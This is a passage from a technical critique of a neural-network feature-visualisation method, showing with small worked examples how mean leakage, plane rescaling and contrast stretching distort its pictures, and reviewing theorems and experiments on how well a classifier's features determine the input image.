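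The clearest case is a seed of zero, for which there is no channel signal at all. The plane at the stem output is then flat, so with an offset of 0.5 the corrector returns 0.5 at all eight positions. The mask turns this into

(0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.5)

This is the sign pattern of the input, with 0.5 where a pixel is positive and 0 where it is negative. Its correlation with the input is 0.92, compared with only 0.32 for the raw gradient, which shows the unit accurately. A loss that compares pictures with photographs could easily favour the sign pattern, even though it contains no information about the unit.

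The corrector at the pixels makes the problem worse by dividing by the standard deviation again. With a scale of 1 and no offset, this stretches the sign pattern to about 0.77 at the positive pixels and −1.29 at the negative ones. An offset of 0.05 at the stem output, a tenth as large, would produce almost the same picture, provided that ε is small enough to ignore. A weak leak can therefore appear at full contrast if the signal alongside it is even weaker.

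This pattern is channel-absent because erasing, say, the third pixel leaves the unit's response at 2. If the stem had a stride, the leak could also contain a grid, which would be input-absent.

A channel that gives no response gets a weight of zero in step 1, so its empty picture does not enter the sum, but the leak can still enter through the other channels' pictures. The signals from all channels of a stage pass through the same correctors, which add the same offsets each time. Because the weights add up to 1, any part of the leak common to all the pictures enters the weighted sum at full strength. It would also make the pictures resemble one another and the photograph. Shu finds the whole scene in every channel's picture and attributes this to the channels, but common offsets could also contribute to this. Sending a zero seed through the trained correctors would show how much of the scene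 appears without any channel signal.

The example proves only that the effect is possible. Its stem has a single channel and no filters, so the mask reaches the pixels intact. In a real stem, dozens of filters have their own masks and offsets, and their leaks may partly cancel when the transposed convolution adds them.

### Why one scale factor is not enough

The recursion has a single c, which suggests that the constants are the only problem: without them, the corrected signal would be the ordinary backward pass multiplied by a number. This holds for one plane. A stage has many, and elsewhere in the first version Shu gives each plane its own scale and offset. Each plane also has its own standard deviation, so c differs from plane to plane. If uⱼ is the signal in plane j and Jⱼᵀ carries it down, the full expression is

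Σⱼ cⱼ Jⱼᵀuⱼ + Σⱼ (offsetⱼ − cⱼ · meanⱼ) Jⱼᵀ1

Even if every constant cancels and the second sum is zero, the first sum points in the same direction as the ordinary backward pass only in special cases, such as when all the cⱼ are equal.

Suppose that the stem has two channels, each of which simply copies the four pixels of the input. The backward pass then adds the two planes together. Let the planes be 10p and 0.1q, with

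p = ½(1, 1, −1, −1) and q = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)

Both patterns have length 1 and a mean of zero, and they are at right angles to each other. The ordinary backward pass gives

10p + 0.1q = (5.05, 4.95, −4.95, −5.05)

which is almost exactly a bright left half and a dark right half. A corrector with scales of 1 and no offsets divides each plane by its own standard deviation, and the planes become (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Their sum is

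(2, 0, 0, −2) = 2(p + q)

The two middle pixels are now blank. The picture is now about 44 degrees away from the true gradient, even though every plane already had zero mean, no offset was involved and every ReLU was on.

More planes allow a larger turn. If the 64 planes in the stem of a ResNet-50 all contributed patterns at right angles to one another, and one plane dominated, giving them equal strength would turn the picture by about 83 degrees. Real planes are unlikely to be arranged this way, so this example illustrates what the operation allows rather than estimating its actual effect.

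Training can't remove the problem, for much the same reason that it can't remove the leak. Scales of 100 and 1 would restore the proportions in this example, but because dividing by the standard deviation has already erased the original ratio, they would also impose 100 to 1 on every other signal, including one in which q is the stronger pattern. A fixed scale without the division would avoid this defect by treating strong and weak signals alike, though it would still change the balance between planes.

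A learned scale may be negative, as the later version states. With a scale of −1 for the second plane, the example gives 2(p − q) = (0, 2, −2, 0), which is blank exactly where 2(p + q) was not. The negative scale swaps bright and dark in that plane's contribution.

Unlike mean leakage, unequal rescaling does not add a pattern at this step. Both p and q were already in the true gradient, and the corrector changed only their proportions. This can still mislead, because a faint trace of the fence in an ear channel's gradient, a hundredth as strong as the ear, could become as strong as the ear. Removing the fence might change the channel's response a little, so the fence would not strictly be channel-absent, but its prominence would come from the corrector.

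These two causes need different remedies. Setting the offsets to zero and not subtracting the mean would stop the leak but leave the planes unequally scaled. Dividing all the planes of a stage by one shared standard deviation would preserve their proportions, but any constant the corrector subtracted or added could still leak.

### Contrast on the screen

Software rescales the array once more after the computation, to convert it to brightness on a screen. Shu's figures use several methods for this. For the pictures of whole stages, he displays each value v as 0.5v + 0.5 and clips the result to between 0 and 1. Because this scale is fixed, a faint picture looks faint.

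He treats the pictures for a class differently. He makes them by combining the channel pictures using the classifier's weights for that class, some of which are negative. For each photograph he shows the sum over the positive weights, the sum over the negative weights with its sign reversed, and the full sum, each stretched separately to full contrast. He mentions the separate stretching in the caption, but its effect is easy to miss.

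Suppose that the positive group gives (10, 6, 10, 6.1) and the negative group, with its sign reversed, gives (10, 6, 10, 6). The full sum is their difference, (0, 0, 0, 0.1). On a scale from 0 to 10 it would look uniformly black, but stretched to its own range it shows one white pixel, as bright as the brightest pixels in the other two pictures. If the positive and negative groups largely cancel, as Shu argues they do, the full sum is likely to be much fainter than either group, and stretching each picture separately hides this. The stretching distorts only the apparent strength of the pattern. Its location is still accurate, and so is any measure based on proportions, such as the share of a picture's energy that falls on the animal.

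The later version also applies the method to ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, with correctors at the stem and between the blocks. Shu shows each of these pictures with and without a contrast adjustment, which lets a viewer see how much the adjustment contributes. The unadjusted pictures have little contrast, and the adjusted ones show the outlines of the animals and a rough layout of the scene. He rightly computes his measurements from the unadjusted arrays.

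With trained correctors, the reconstructions of 185 pet photographs had on average 8.1% of the original photograph's contrast, compared with 6.9% with untrained correctors and 0.3% without any. The untrained correctors raised the contrast more than twentyfold, although their reconstructions were almost uncorrelated with the photographs. Shu distinguishes between contrast that comes from normalisation alone and alignment that comes from training.

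The average trained picture would need to be multiplied by about 12 to match the photograph's contrast. The same factor would bring the untrained pictures to about 85% of the photograph's contrast and leave the uncorrected ones below 4%. If the software stretched each picture separately, all three kinds could look equally strong.

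## Whether structure can be confined to the pixels a channel responds to

In the eight-pixel example, subtracting a mean at an inner layer produced a pattern on four pixels that have no effect on the unit. In the first version of his preprint, Shu claims that his corrected pictures can vary only in the region that the active channels respond to, which would rule out such patterns. The plain energy gradient does have a guarantee of this kind, with a short proof.

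### The guarantee for the energy gradient

A channel has a response h_q at each position q. Its *effective field* for a given photograph is the set of pixels that have a nonzero derivative for at least one nonzero response. The energy gradient at pixel p is

Σ h_q · ∂h_q/∂x_p

with the sum over all positions. Suppose p lies outside the effective field. At every position, either the response is zero or its derivative with respect to p is zero, since otherwise p would be in the field. Every term therefore vanishes, and the picture is blank at p.

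In the toy network, the responses near the image (3, 1, 2, 5) are x₃ − x₂ and x₄ − x₂, so the field consists of the last three pixels. The energy gradient is zero at the first pixel, as the guarantee requires, but the DeconvNet's picture is not, so the guarantee does not hold for every well-known method.

A pixel inside the field can also be blank if contributions from different positions cancel. Shu argues in the first version that exact cancellation is so rare that the gradient normally fills the whole field.

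Shu's first proof is for ReLU networks and counts only positive responses as active. A ReLU never gives a negative response, so its positive responses are the same as its nonzero ones. This isn't true of GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU used in ConvNeXt-Base, one of the networks he tests. GELU turns an input of −1 into about −0.159, and its slope there is about −0.083. If a pixel with the value −1 feeds only a GELU unit, with a weight of 1, the energy gradient at the pixel is the product of these two numbers, about 0.013. The first definition would put the pixel outside the field because the response is negative, even though the gradient is nonzero. Shu therefore wrote that the containment was only approximate for such activations. His later version counts every nonzero response as active, and the proof then holds exactly for GELU too, wherever the derivatives exist.

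The wider definition weakens the guarantee for GELU networks. A ReLU that is off can exclude a pixel from the effective field. GELU outputs exactly zero only when its input is zero, and its slope is zero at only one point, so it excludes hardly any pixels. The effective field then includes practically every pixel within reach of the filters.

### The "zero structural hallucination" corollary

The last corrector gives each colour plane a new mean, so a corrected picture is rarely zero anywhere. The first version's Corollary 1, titled "Zero Structural Hallucination", therefore concerns differences between neighbouring pixels. According to the corollary, the weighted sum of the channel pictures can have a nonzero difference only at pixels in or next to E, the union of the effective fields of all active channels in the stage.

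The margin of one pixel is needed only because a zero pixel can differ from a nonzero neighbour. In the row (0, 0, 3, 0, 0), only the third pixel is nonzero, but the second pixel also differs from its right-hand neighbour.

Shu calls the corollary a "strict algebraic identity" in the main text and proves it in an appendix. The last corrector creates no difference where there was none, so it is enough to show that the signal entering it is zero outside E. Without inner correctors, that signal would be the energy gradient, and the guarantee above would complete the proof.

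The inner correctors need a separate argument because they cause mean leakage. Shu includes this leakage in the proof, and he notes elsewhere in the appendix that a structured error persists when every offset is zero. To keep the leakage inside E, he adds the "nested effective field condition", which the main-text corollary omits. This condition requires every pixel in the effective field of a channel at an earlier stage to lie in the effective field of some active channel at the stage being drawn. Leakage from an earlier stage could then reach only pixels already in E.

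However, this argument places each corrector one level too high. In the method, corrector k acts after the signal has passed back through stage k, so it normalises planes of the level below, but in the proof it normalises the planes of stage k itself. The first stage is numbered 0 and the level below it is the stem's output, so the proof omits the corrector that the method applies there. The nested condition also starts at stage 0 and leaves out the stem. It is therefore empty for pictures of the first stage, and the proof treats their backward pass as if it had no inner corrector.

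The eight-pixel example falls into this gap. Its deeper unit can be a first-stage channel, computed by a convolution with a single weight and a stride of 8. The effective field is the first pixel alone, so the corollary allows differences only at the first two pixels. With every offset at zero and every scale at 1, the signal entering the last corrector is about

(2.65, 0, −0.38, 0, −0.38, 0, −0.38, −0.38)

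Each of the first six pixels differs from its right-hand neighbour, so the third to sixth break the rule. The last corrector multiplies all these differences by the same nonzero number, so it can't remove them. The corollary is therefore false as stated. The nested condition doesn't prevent this, because there is nothing to check for this stage.

The violation is fairly small in this case, with about 92% of the signal's squared size still at the first pixel. But Shu claims the containment "holds exactly", whatever the size of the other errors, so one counterexample refutes the claim.

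The guarantee for the energy gradient does not hold here because it requires the signal to stay at zero at pixels the channel does not respond to, and subtracting the mean makes the signal nonzero there.

Extending the nested condition to the stem would make the proof work, but the result would be nearly circular. The condition would then require E to contain every pixel that any active stem output depends on. The corrected signal can reach the pixels only through the stem, so this requirement alone would keep it inside E. The example would not satisfy the extended condition.

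Even a repaired corollary would not confine a channel's picture to the pixels that channel responds to, because E combines the fields of all active channels. If one channel responds to the dog's ear and another to the fence, E includes both places, so the ear channel's picture could show the fence without violating the corollary. A viewer would want to exclude the fence from that picture because the ear channel does not respond to it.

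### What the later version claims instead

In the later version, Corollary 1 is retitled "Local Spatial Action of LAC" and makes a much narrower claim, that a single corrector multiplies all differences within its plane by the same number. This is correct, but it covers only one plane at one level. It does not describe what happens when the backward pass carries that plane through the next layers and mixes it with others, which is where leakage becomes visible.

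Shu now proves that, for the complete backward pass, the differences in the finished picture lie within one pixel of the stem's support, which is the set of pixels that have a nonzero derivative for at least one stem output. The step before the last corrector multiplies the signal by the transposed Jacobian of the stem, so a pixel on which no stem output depends receives zero. The last corrector then creates no new differences. This holds for any signal the inner correctors could produce, so the proof needs no assumption about them.

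The result is so general that it can be true without excluding any pixels. In the eight-pixel example, the stem's ReLU is on at the first, third, fifth, seventh and eighth pixels, which form the support. Each of the other three pixels is next to one of these, so the support and its one-pixel margin cover the whole row.

Confining structure to the stem's support, the pixels that affect at least one of its active outputs, is unlikely to exclude much in a real network either. The stem of a ResNet-50 has 64 filters whose positions overlap heavily, so the support should include nearly every pixel of a photograph. More importantly, the support is the same whichever channel is drawn, including the ear and fence channels, and for a seed of zero, so a viewer can't use it to tell whether a channel responded to what its picture shows.

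The later version therefore retracts the main claim, although the corollary keeps its number. The main text no longer includes the phrases "Zero Structural Hallucination" and "strict algebraic identity", or the claim of containment in the effective fields. This is an improvement, because what remains on this point is correct.

The wording of the first version also made its comparison with other methods misleading. Shu criticises the inversion method of Mahendran and Vedaldi for "locally hallucinated textures", which he describes as patterns "absent from the encoder's response". This criticism is about what the pictures show, but the guarantee he claims for his own pictures covers only where structure appears. Judged on location alone, the pictures he criticises might also have had "zero structural hallucination".

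He also writes there that training without an image prior is "precisely the property that enables the zero-hallucination guarantee". But the proof does not depend on the training loss, so its argument about location would apply equally to correctors trained with an image prior. The later version still states that the loss contains no prior, which is true and relevant to where textures come from, but no longer derives a guarantee from it.

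### How much a true containment would exclude

Suppose that a method did confine every channel's picture to the channel's own effective field, as the energy gradient does. How useful this would be depends on the size of the field. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, give a formula for the width of the patch that can affect a single response:

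width = 1 + Σ (kernel size − 1) × (product of the strides of all earlier layers)

The stem of a ResNet-50 starts with a 7×7 convolution with a stride of 2, which gives a receptive field 7 pixels wide. The 3×3 max-pooling then adds 2 × 2 = 4 pixels, for a width of 11, and its stride of 2 raises the product of the strides to 4. The first stage has three 3×3 convolutions, each of which adds 2 × 4 = 8 pixels, so the width reaches 35 pixels.

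Araujo and colleagues report that the final layer of a ResNet-50 has a receptive field 483 pixels wide, while the usual input photograph is 224 pixels wide. Their figures for stride and padding imply that even a response in the corner of the final 7×7 grid can draw on every pixel of the photograph.

The exact width depends on which layers have the strides. For the variant supplied with PyTorch, a common software library, the formula gives 91 pixels after the second stage, 267 after the third and 427 after the last. A final-layer response in the first row or column does not depend on a strip ten pixels wide on the far side of the photograph, but all other final-layer responses can depend on the whole photograph.

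These widths are upper limits, since inactive ReLUs can remove pixels from the effective field. But very many paths connect each pixel to a deep response, and a channel usually has several active responses, so large gaps are unlikely. Shu himself relies on this to justify the nested condition, saying that "active positions at any sufficiently deep level cover the entire input grid". If they do, the corollary holds for those levels, but only because no pixel lies outside E.

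His main evidence is pictures of individual channels in the deepest stage, which show the whole scene. Containment cannot show whether those scenes come from the channels, because the region it permits is the whole photograph. It could exclude something in the first stage. There, the field of a channel that responds only to the ear ends within about 17 pixels of its active positions, so a fence 50 pixels away would be outside it. But this is also the stage where the proof omits the only inner corrector and where the eight-pixel example applies.

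A pixel also counts as inside the field however weak its influence. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (2017) shows that influence within the field approaches a bell shape as networks get deeper, and is mostly concentrated in a fraction of the field. The paper's "effective receptive field" is this smaller area, not the set of all pixels with a nonzero derivative. A picture's strongest edge could therefore lie at a pixel that barely affects the channel, and the picture would still pass a test of location.

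Counting only the influential pixels would give a smaller region, though perhaps not small enough. *Scaling Up Your Kernels to 31x31* (2022) reports measurements for ResNet-101 on 50 ImageNet photographs resized to 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. A central area 103 pixels wide accounted for 20% of the total contribution, and an area about 495 pixels wide, with 23.4% of the pixels, accounted for over 99%. The larger area is more than twice the width of an ordinary input. The shares could differ on smaller photographs and in other networks, but a region chosen to include 99% of the influence on a deep response may well still cover the photograph.

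The test only checks for structure outside the channel's receptive field, so any pattern inside the field passes, including the grid that strides produce. Painting every pixel outside the field a uniform grey would make any method pass without correcting anything inside it.

For an early channel, where location matters, the energy gradient is the safest choice. Keeping only the rescaling in the inner correctors would also stop the leak, but would not guarantee that the picture stays within the field. Suppose a unit receives the same pixel through two stem channels, with weights of 1 and −1. The contributions cancel in the true gradient, so the pixel is outside the field. If the correctors multiply the two planes by 2 and 2.3, a value of −0.3 times the response remains at that pixel. Such exact cancellation should be rare in a trained network, so rescaling alone would keep nearly all of the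 picture within the field.

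## How far a picture with the right features can be from the input

Methods that match features, such as inversion by optimisation, could in principle offer a stronger guarantee than a limit on where structure may appear. If a picture V has nearly the same features as the photograph x, and different images always have clearly different features, then V must be close to x.

### From matching features to matching pixels

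Let F(x) be the features of x in some layer. Suppose there is a number m > 0 such that, for any two images a and b in some set,

‖F(a) − F(b)‖ ≥ m‖a − b‖

This is a *lower Lipschitz bound*. If V and x both belong to the set, and their features differ by at most e, then

m‖V − x‖ ≤ ‖F(V) − F(x)‖ ≤ e

and so ‖V − x‖ ≤ e/m.

Anyone can measure e, even for Shu's pictures, by running the finished picture through the network. Finding m is harder because it has to hold for every pair of images in the set. If two different images in the set have the same features, m is zero and there is no bound.

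For example, let a layer compute two features from two pixels, their sum and a tenth of their difference:

F(x) = (x₁ + x₂, 0.1(x₁ − x₂))

Here m is 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. The photograph (3, 1) has the features (4, 0.2), and the picture (3.5, 0.5) has (4, 0.3). The mismatch e is 0.1, so the bound is 0.1/0.14 ≈ 0.71, which is exactly the distance between the two images. By the relative measure that Mahendran and Vedaldi minimise, the mismatch is only about 0.0006. That match looks excellent, but the error in the pixels is 22% of the photograph's norm.

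If the layer computes only the sum, as the two-pixel scanner did, (1, −1) is a null direction and m is zero. A picture can then match the features perfectly and have any amount of contrast between its two pixels.

A finite bound limits the total error but not how that error is spread across the picture. Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 1 and a picture of 224 × 224 pixels in three colours lies within a distance of 10 of the photograph. If the error is spread evenly, each value is off by about 0.026, which is hard to see. But the same distance allows a patch of 10 × 10 pixels to be wrong by the full range in one colour.

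The constant m differs from the *upper* Lipschitz constant, which limits how much the features can change when the image changes a little. Mahendran and Vedaldi see an apparent conflict between two findings: tiny, deliberately chosen changes to an image can change a network's classification, yet the early layers are largely invertible. They suggest that such changes hardly ever occur in natural images. But both findings can be true even if such changes do occur there, because sensitivity to small changes depends on the upper constant and invertibility depends on m. For example, a layer that computes (100x₁, x₂) multiplies any change in the first pixel by 100, but one can still recover every image from its features.

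### Counting the directions that features leave free

The layer sizes of a trained classifier rule out m > 0 in some cases. A ResNet-50 takes in 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Near almost any photograph it acts as a linear map plus a constant, because a small enough change switches no ReLU and doesn't change which entry is largest in any max-pooling window. A linear map from n numbers to a smaller number k sends at least n − k independent directions to zero, so moving the photograph a short way along one of these leaves the features exactly the same. So m is zero for any set that contains all the pixel arrays near such a photograph.

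The table applies this arithmetic to the standard layer sizes.

| Features of a ResNet-50 | Number of values | Free directions, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Stem, after max-pooling | 200,704 | 0 |
| One channel of the first stage | 3,136 | 147,392 |
| Third stage, all channels | 200,704 | 0 |
| Last stage, all channels | 100,352 | 50,176 |
| One channel of the last stage | 49 | 150,479 |
| Last stage, after averaging each channel | 2,048 | 148,480 |

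The last stage therefore leaves at least a third of all directions free, and the averaged features leave nearly 99% free. A single channel leaves almost all of them free, even in the first stage. If a method returns a complete scene from one channel's response, most of that scene must come from something other than that response.

The zeros in the table mean only that the count does not force a loss. The real loss can be larger, because a ReLU that is off does not pass on small changes in its input. Gilbert, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Understanding the Invertibility of Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that on average 45.9% of the values after VGG-16's third pooling layer were nonzero for ImageNet photographs. That layer has 200,704 values, more than the input has, but only about 92,000 of them are active for a typical photograph. This leaves at least 58,000 independent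 directions in which a small change to the photograph does not change the layer's values.

These counts don't measure how far a picture with the right features can be from the input. Moving along a free direction may leave the features unchanged only until the next ReLU switches, which could happen after a change too small to see. The counts also don't show whether the free directions look like faint noise or like a fence.

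### When a layer can be inverted

Several theorems give conditions under which a layer keeps all the information in its input. *Globally Injective ReLU Networks* (Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues, 2020) gives an exact condition for a single ReLU layer without biases. Such a layer is *injective*, meaning that it gives different outputs for different inputs, if and only if the filters with non-negative responses span the input space for every input. An input and its negative switch on opposite filters, and each needs at least n filters for n pixels, so an injective layer needs at least 2n outputs.

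The four filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), used earlier to show how the backward pass copies a patch, meet this condition with the fewest possible outputs. For this layer m is 1, so a picture whose responses match the patch's to within e lies within e of the patch. Without the last filter, the layer is no longer injective, because the patches (−3, −1) and (−4, −2) both give the responses (0, 0, 2).

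Puthawala and colleagues also prove a lower Lipschitz bound for injective layers. Their constant is the smallest singular value that any attainable set of active filters can have, divided by √(2N), where N is the number of outputs. For the four filters this gives 0.5, which is a valid bound but only half the true value. The division weakens the bound far more in a large layer. The first convolution of a ResNet-50 has 802,816 outputs, so even with no biases and a smallest singular value of 1, the theorem would guarantee only m ≥ 0.0008. A feature mismatch of 0.01 would then allow a pixel distance of almost 13.

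That first convolution has 5.3 times as many outputs as inputs, so it passes the test of size. However, Puthawala and colleagues show that filters with negative biases do not help make a layer injective over all possible inputs, because those filters are all off near the zero image. Each of the 64 filters supplies 12,544 outputs, so injectivity requires at least 24 filters with a bias of zero or more, counting the shift from batch normalisation as part of the bias. One could check this in a trained network, but passing would not be sufficient, because those filters would still have to span the input space for every input.

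We can't tell whether the layer is injective from a theorem about random weights either. As a fully connected layer with random Gaussian weights grows, the probability that it is injective tends to 1 if it has at least 10.5 times as many outputs as inputs, and to 0 if it has at most 3.3 times as many. The factor of 5.3 is between these two thresholds, and the theorem wouldn't apply to a convolution anyway, because its weights repeat.

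Puthawala and colleagues show why testing only a few images can mislead. They took a random layer with 2.1 times as many outputs as inputs, which earlier work had shown to be invertible around a given point. They then moved gradually from handwritten digits towards an image built from the negative average of the filters. Some images along the way activated too few filters, so each shares its features with infinitely many nearby images. Inverting some photographs successfully is therefore weak evidence for a constant that must hold for all of them.

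A network is injective if every layer is, but it can also be injective when some layers are not. VGG-16's second convolution fails the injectivity test because it has only as many outputs as inputs. The network could still give different features to every pair of different photographs, because the second convolution receives only what the first can produce. Batch normalisation does not affect injectivity after training, but layer, instance and group normalisation destroy it because they discard the signal's own mean and scale.

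Pooling also discards information. *Signal Recovery from Pooling Representations* (Bruna, Szlam and LeCun, 2013) studies layers that apply many filters, sort the responses into groups and keep one number per group, such as the largest absolute value. With random Gaussian filters and no ReLU, the output of such a layer almost certainly determines the input, up to a change of sign, if there are at least four groups per input value. About two groups per input value are enough if each group's number is the square root of its summed squared responses. Larger groups do not change these results, but they can affect how stable the inversion is. ResNet-50's stem keeps only 1.3 values per input value after max-pooling, and its filters are not random and are followed by a ReLU, so the theorem neither guarantees nor rules out recovery there.

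For ReLUs without pooling, Bruna and colleagues give a lower bound on m equal to the smallest singular value among all attainable sets of active filters. A one-pixel example shows that this value can be too large. The filters 1 and −1 turn the images 1 and −1 into (1, 0) and (0, 1). The images are 2 apart and the features only √2, so m is at most 0.71, but the formula gives 1. Puthawala and colleagues also warn that this simple estimate is too large, which is why they include their extra factor.

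### A reconstruction bound tested on VGG-16

Gilbert and colleagues bound the error of one specific reconstruction, which makes their theorem easier to compare with measurements. They assume that a layer's input x is a sum of a few filter patterns, x = Wᵀz, where W holds the filters and most entries of z are zero. Each block of z has at most one nonzero entry, which mirrors max-pooling. They also assume that Wᵀ nearly preserves the length of every such z, changing its squared length by at most a fraction δ. They prove that random Gaussian filters probably have this property if they are large enough relative to the number of nonzero entries.

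The reconstruction applies the filters, keeps the largest response in each block, and multiplies by Wᵀ. If the same δ covers both single codes and combinations of two, the relative error is at most

5δ/(1 − δ) × √((1 + δ)/(1 − δ))

The bound is 28% with δ = 0.05. With δ = 0.15 it exceeds 100%, which is the error of a blank picture, so it excludes very little.

Gilbert and colleagues estimated codes from real activations in one late layer of VGG-16 and found length ratios within roughly 0.05 of 1, which they take as support for the theory. But the assumption concerns every sparse code, and codes outside the sample could have larger distortions. The learned filters also overlap far more than the theory allows. In the second convolution, the largest overlap between two filters of length 1 was 0.734, compared with 0.122 for random filters.

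The reconstruction errors were much larger than 28%. When Gilbert and colleagues used learned filters to recover the outputs of the first four pooling layers and rescaled the results to the original length, the relative errors ranged from 90% to 105%. Completely unrelated activations would give an error of about 141%. Random filters did only slightly better, at 86% to 99%, so overlapping filters are probably not the main problem. It seems more likely that real activations do not have the assumed sparse form.

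The pictures looked better than one would expect from these numbers, because a trained decoder turned the recovered activations into images. At the fourth pooling layer, the image error was 38% with the recovered activations and 44% with random ones. The decoder also received the positions of the maxima in the pooling layers, and these alone let it draw rough object shapes. Most of the likeness therefore came from the decoder and the positions. The DeconvNet has the same advantage, as Mahendran and Vedaldi point out.

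### Bounds that depend on which images are possible

Since m is zero for arbitrary pixel arrays, any useful bound has to apply to a restricted set of images. Research on image reconstruction provides a way to choose that set and also shows what no restriction can achieve.

Suppose a photograph x and the same photograph with a fence added, x + d, have identical features. A method that uses only the features must return the same picture P for both. By the triangle inequality, its errors ‖P − x‖ and ‖P − (x + d)‖ add up to at least ‖d‖. If the method reconstructs the photograph with the fence perfectly, the picture it returns for the photograph without the fence also contains the whole fence.

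If the features differ slightly, a method can recover both photographs accurately, but only if its output changes a lot when the features change a little. For the layer that computes a sum and a tenth of a difference, the images (3, 1) and (1, 3) are 2.83 apart and their features are 0.4 apart. A method accurate to within 0.1 on both images must change its output by at least 2.63 when the features change by 0.4, a factor of 6.6. With a hundredth of the difference, the factor would be 66.

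Gottschling and colleagues develop this trade-off in *The Troublesome Kernel* (*SIAM Review*; first preprint 2020). ("Kernel" means the null space, not a filter.) They show that a method that performs too well on a single image can transfer that image's details to another. A method that performs too well on two or more images can either do this or become unstable. In methods prone to these failures, they are not rare, and standard training may encourage them. The results also cover operators that shrink some patterns almost to nothing.

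The instability is less of a problem for feature visualisation than for a scanner, because noise in a scan is unavoidable, while a computer can calculate a photograph's features to many digits. But a search stops before the match is perfect, and the remaining mismatch has much the same effect as noise. If the allowed mismatch is 0.4, a search could return (1, 3) when the input was (3, 1).

*On Hallucinations in Inverse Problems* (Iagaru, Gottschling and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory from linear to non-linear measurements. The measurement must be continuous, with added noise. The features of a ReLU network meet this requirement if we treat the mismatch as noise. The paper's main quantity is the *kernel size*, the largest distance between two allowed images that could give the same noisy measurement. If the noise has size at most ε, the kernel size is at most 2ε/m. It can remain finite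 when m is zero, because the set of allowed images is bounded.

An earlier theorem they cite shows that every method has a worst-case error of at least half the kernel size. They add an upper limit, the full kernel size, for methods that return only allowed images with matching features. Suppose a layer computes only the sum of two pixels, each between 0 and 4, with almost no noise. The kernel size is then 5.66, the distance between the images (4, 0) and (0, 4). If the sum is 4, the answer (2, 2) is wrong by at most 2.83, but the answer (4, 0) can be wrong by 5.66.

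Requiring a realistic picture can therefore increase the worst-case error. If the only real images were (3, 1) and (1, 3), the blurred average (2, 2) would be off by 1.41 in either case, while a realistic guess could be off by 2.83. Learned decoders that minimise squared error produce the blurred average, while generators produce a realistic guess. Iagaru and colleagues prove that whenever several allowed images fit a measurement, a method that returns a single realistic image with matching features will insert a false detail for some input.

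*Average Kernel Sizes* (2025) gives a similar result for average errors on a finite set of images. The smallest average error that any method can achieve is between half the average kernel size and the full average kernel size. This result is more relevant to a typical photograph than a worst-case bound, but it still depends on knowing which images have the same features.

Iagaru and colleagues estimate this from data. For each measurement, they collect the images in a dataset that fit it within the noise and take the largest distance between any two. They tested the approach on enlarging low-resolution digits and satellite images and on accelerated MRI, not on classifiers. For a classifier, one could collect all the photographs whose features lie within a chosen tolerance of a target. A large distance between two of them would prove that the features only loosely determine the image, but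 a small distance would prove little, because the estimate approaches the true value from below. With a strict tolerance, most photographs would probably have no others close enough in features to compare, and the estimate would be zero however ambiguous the features were.

They also allow measures of distance that count only a chosen region of the image, so one could bound the error in the 10 × 10 patch separately. But no one has a precise description of the set of natural photographs, so the upper limit still can't be determined for a trained classifier.

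### What searches for matching features find

Experiments can at least show how different two images with nearly the same features can look. Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed one photograph four times from the 1,000 numbers in the last layer of the classifier VGG-M, and got four different pictures. They also concluded from their inversions that several layers keep "photographically accurate information" about the image. However, their image prior helped to select the reconstructions, so a close reconstruction from an early layer does not show that the features alone determine the photograph.

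Part of the starting image can also remain in the final picture. Each step of the search moves the picture by Jᵀ times the feature mismatch, which has no component along a null direction. In the layer that computes only the sum, a search for the response 4 ends at (2.5, 1.5) if it starts from (1, 0), and at (1.5, 2.5) if it starts from (0, 1). Both pictures match the response exactly, and the difference between the two pixels in each comes entirely from the starting image. In a real network J changes during the search, so the search can alter more of the starting image, but it is not guaranteed to.

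Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) found that training can change this behaviour. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, they inverted networks trained to withstand small, deliberately harmful changes to the pixels. Their searches produced pictures that resembled the target, even without an image prior and when starting from noise or an unrelated photograph. With ordinary networks, the pictures matched the target's features but did not look like it.

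This does not mean that robust networks have a positive m. Robust training leaves the layer sizes unchanged, so a robust ResNet-50 has at least 148,480 free directions near almost any photograph, as an ordinary one does. The training discourages large responses to small input changes, which concerns the upper constant, not m. The experiment shows where searches from those starting points tend to end, but other images with the same features may look quite different.

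Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made images whose features in a chosen layer match those of a natural image, and reported the results in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The name comes from colour science, where metamers are lights with different spectra that look the same to people. They started each image from noise, adjusted it until the features matched, and then asked people to name what they saw. People recognised few of the metamers made from the late layers of ordinary networks, although the networks classified them like the originals. Robust training made the metamers easier to recognise, but people still recognised fewer of them than the networks did.

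These metamers are clearly not small variations on the originals, although failure to recognise an image is not a measure of pixel distance. They show that the free directions of a trained classifier can lead far from the photograph, which counting dimensions could not establish. Repeating the search with other starting images and priors is therefore a useful check, as it is for activation maximisation, provided that one keeps only the results whose features match equally well. Even if all these results share a pattern, the features may not require it, since the searches may have missed matching images that lack it.
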